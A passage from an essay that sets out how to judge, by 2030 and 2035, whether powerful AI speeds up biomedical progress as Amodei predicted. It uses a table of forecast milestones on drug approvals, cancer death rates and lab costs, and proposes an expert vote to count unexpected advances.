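The hardest predictions may not be resolved until after people have stopped paying attention. Nobody can confirm a lifespan of 150 by 2037, and a drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease might not reduce deaths until the 2040s. Counting such predictions as failures would be unfair to Amodei, who warned about the delay, and dropping them would leave only what was easy to measure. It is better to report them as unresolved and to publish, before the start date, which milestones should be resolved by each year.

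The last mistake is to credit powerful AI with work that came before it. At the average pace, a drug approved in 2035 will have entered human trials around the middle of 2024. So even if 150 drugs were approved in 2035, most could come from research done before powerful AI existed. The question about first human doses is much less prone to this mistake, although a drug that entered trials in 2030 might still have been found in 2027. A mouse brain map finished in 2032 would need similar care, because E11 Bio was working on the technology long before 2028.

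### What to expect by 2030 and by 2035

Powerful AI would have existed for three years at the end of 2030 and for eight at the end of 2035, when two years of Amodei's longer window would remain. The table shows roughly what each view predicts. The middle column assumes progress runs about three times as fast as before.

| Measure | Favors the claim | Favors a weaker speed-up | Favors no speed-up |
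|---|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | | |
| Price of DNA per base | 1 cent or less | 2–5 cents | About 10 cents |
| Time to clone a gene | A day or less | 2–3 days | Up to a week |
| Cancer death rate | About 127 | About 127 | About 127 |
| **By 2035** | | | |
| Approved drugs first tested in people since 2030 | 30 or more | 10–29 | Fewer than 10 |
| Novel drug approvals in the year | 150 or more | 75–149 | About 50 |
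| Cancer death rate | 76 or less | About 108 | About 118 |
| Life expectancy | 85 or more | 82–84 | About 81 |

The cancer row for 2030 is the same in every column because even a very fast cure would barely have reached patients by then. The 2030 evidence must come from laboratories and the early stages of trials, so it can change the odds only moderately. If all three laboratory milestones failed, belief in the claim should fall by perhaps only half or two-thirds. If all three succeeded, it would still be unclear whether faster experiments lead to better medicine.

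By 2035 the results could be close to decisive in either direction. Mixed results would also be informative:

- If experiments became much faster but approvals and death rates stayed on trend, discovery would probably have sped up while trials had not, which would count against Amodei's timetable.
- If approvals tripled but few of the new drugs had large effects, companies would mostly be producing more of the same kind of medicine.
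- If death rates fell quickly while laboratories and trials had barely changed, the likeliest explanation would be something else, such as wider use of GLP-1 drugs or less smoking.

A cancer death rate of about 108 would be harder to interpret, because it fits both a threefold speed-up and a tenfold speed-up that reached patients two to three years later than expected. The figures for 2036 and 2037 would help to distinguish them, because the rate should fall by about 4% a year with a threefold speed-up and about 15% a year with a tenfold one.

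### Advances that nobody listed

Any list written in advance will leave out discoveries that nobody expected. A list from 2009 would probably not have mentioned CRISPR gene editing, which researchers demonstrated in 2012. McCarty gives the more recent example of glycoRNAs, RNA molecules with sugars attached, which nobody had seen because the standard methods for studying RNA filtered them out. If powerful AI mostly produced such surprises, medicine could be transformed while the list showed only modest progress.

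This is a serious objection, especially to a claim about discoveries, but a list can keep room for the unexpected by adding a vote:

> In January 2036, how many biomedical advances made since 1 January 2028, and not covered by the other questions, will at least 7 of 11 biologists and doctors judge to be at least as important as CRISPR gene editing?

The vote needs a baseline, because unexpected advances also occur in ordinary decades. Before the start date, the same panel could apply the question to 2010–2017 and count the advances that a list from 2009 would have missed. If it found one or two, meeting a threshold of eight would mean a large speed-up. Without this baseline, unlisted advances could only help the claim, and a defender could always find a few.

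The panel might still overrate well-publicized recent work or overlook a discovery whose uses weren't yet clear. A second vote in 2046 would correct some of these errors. For the first vote, the writer could limit the likelihood ratio to 5 in advance. Unexpected advances could then raise a 10% belief in the claim to 36%, but only results from trials or death rates could raise it much further.
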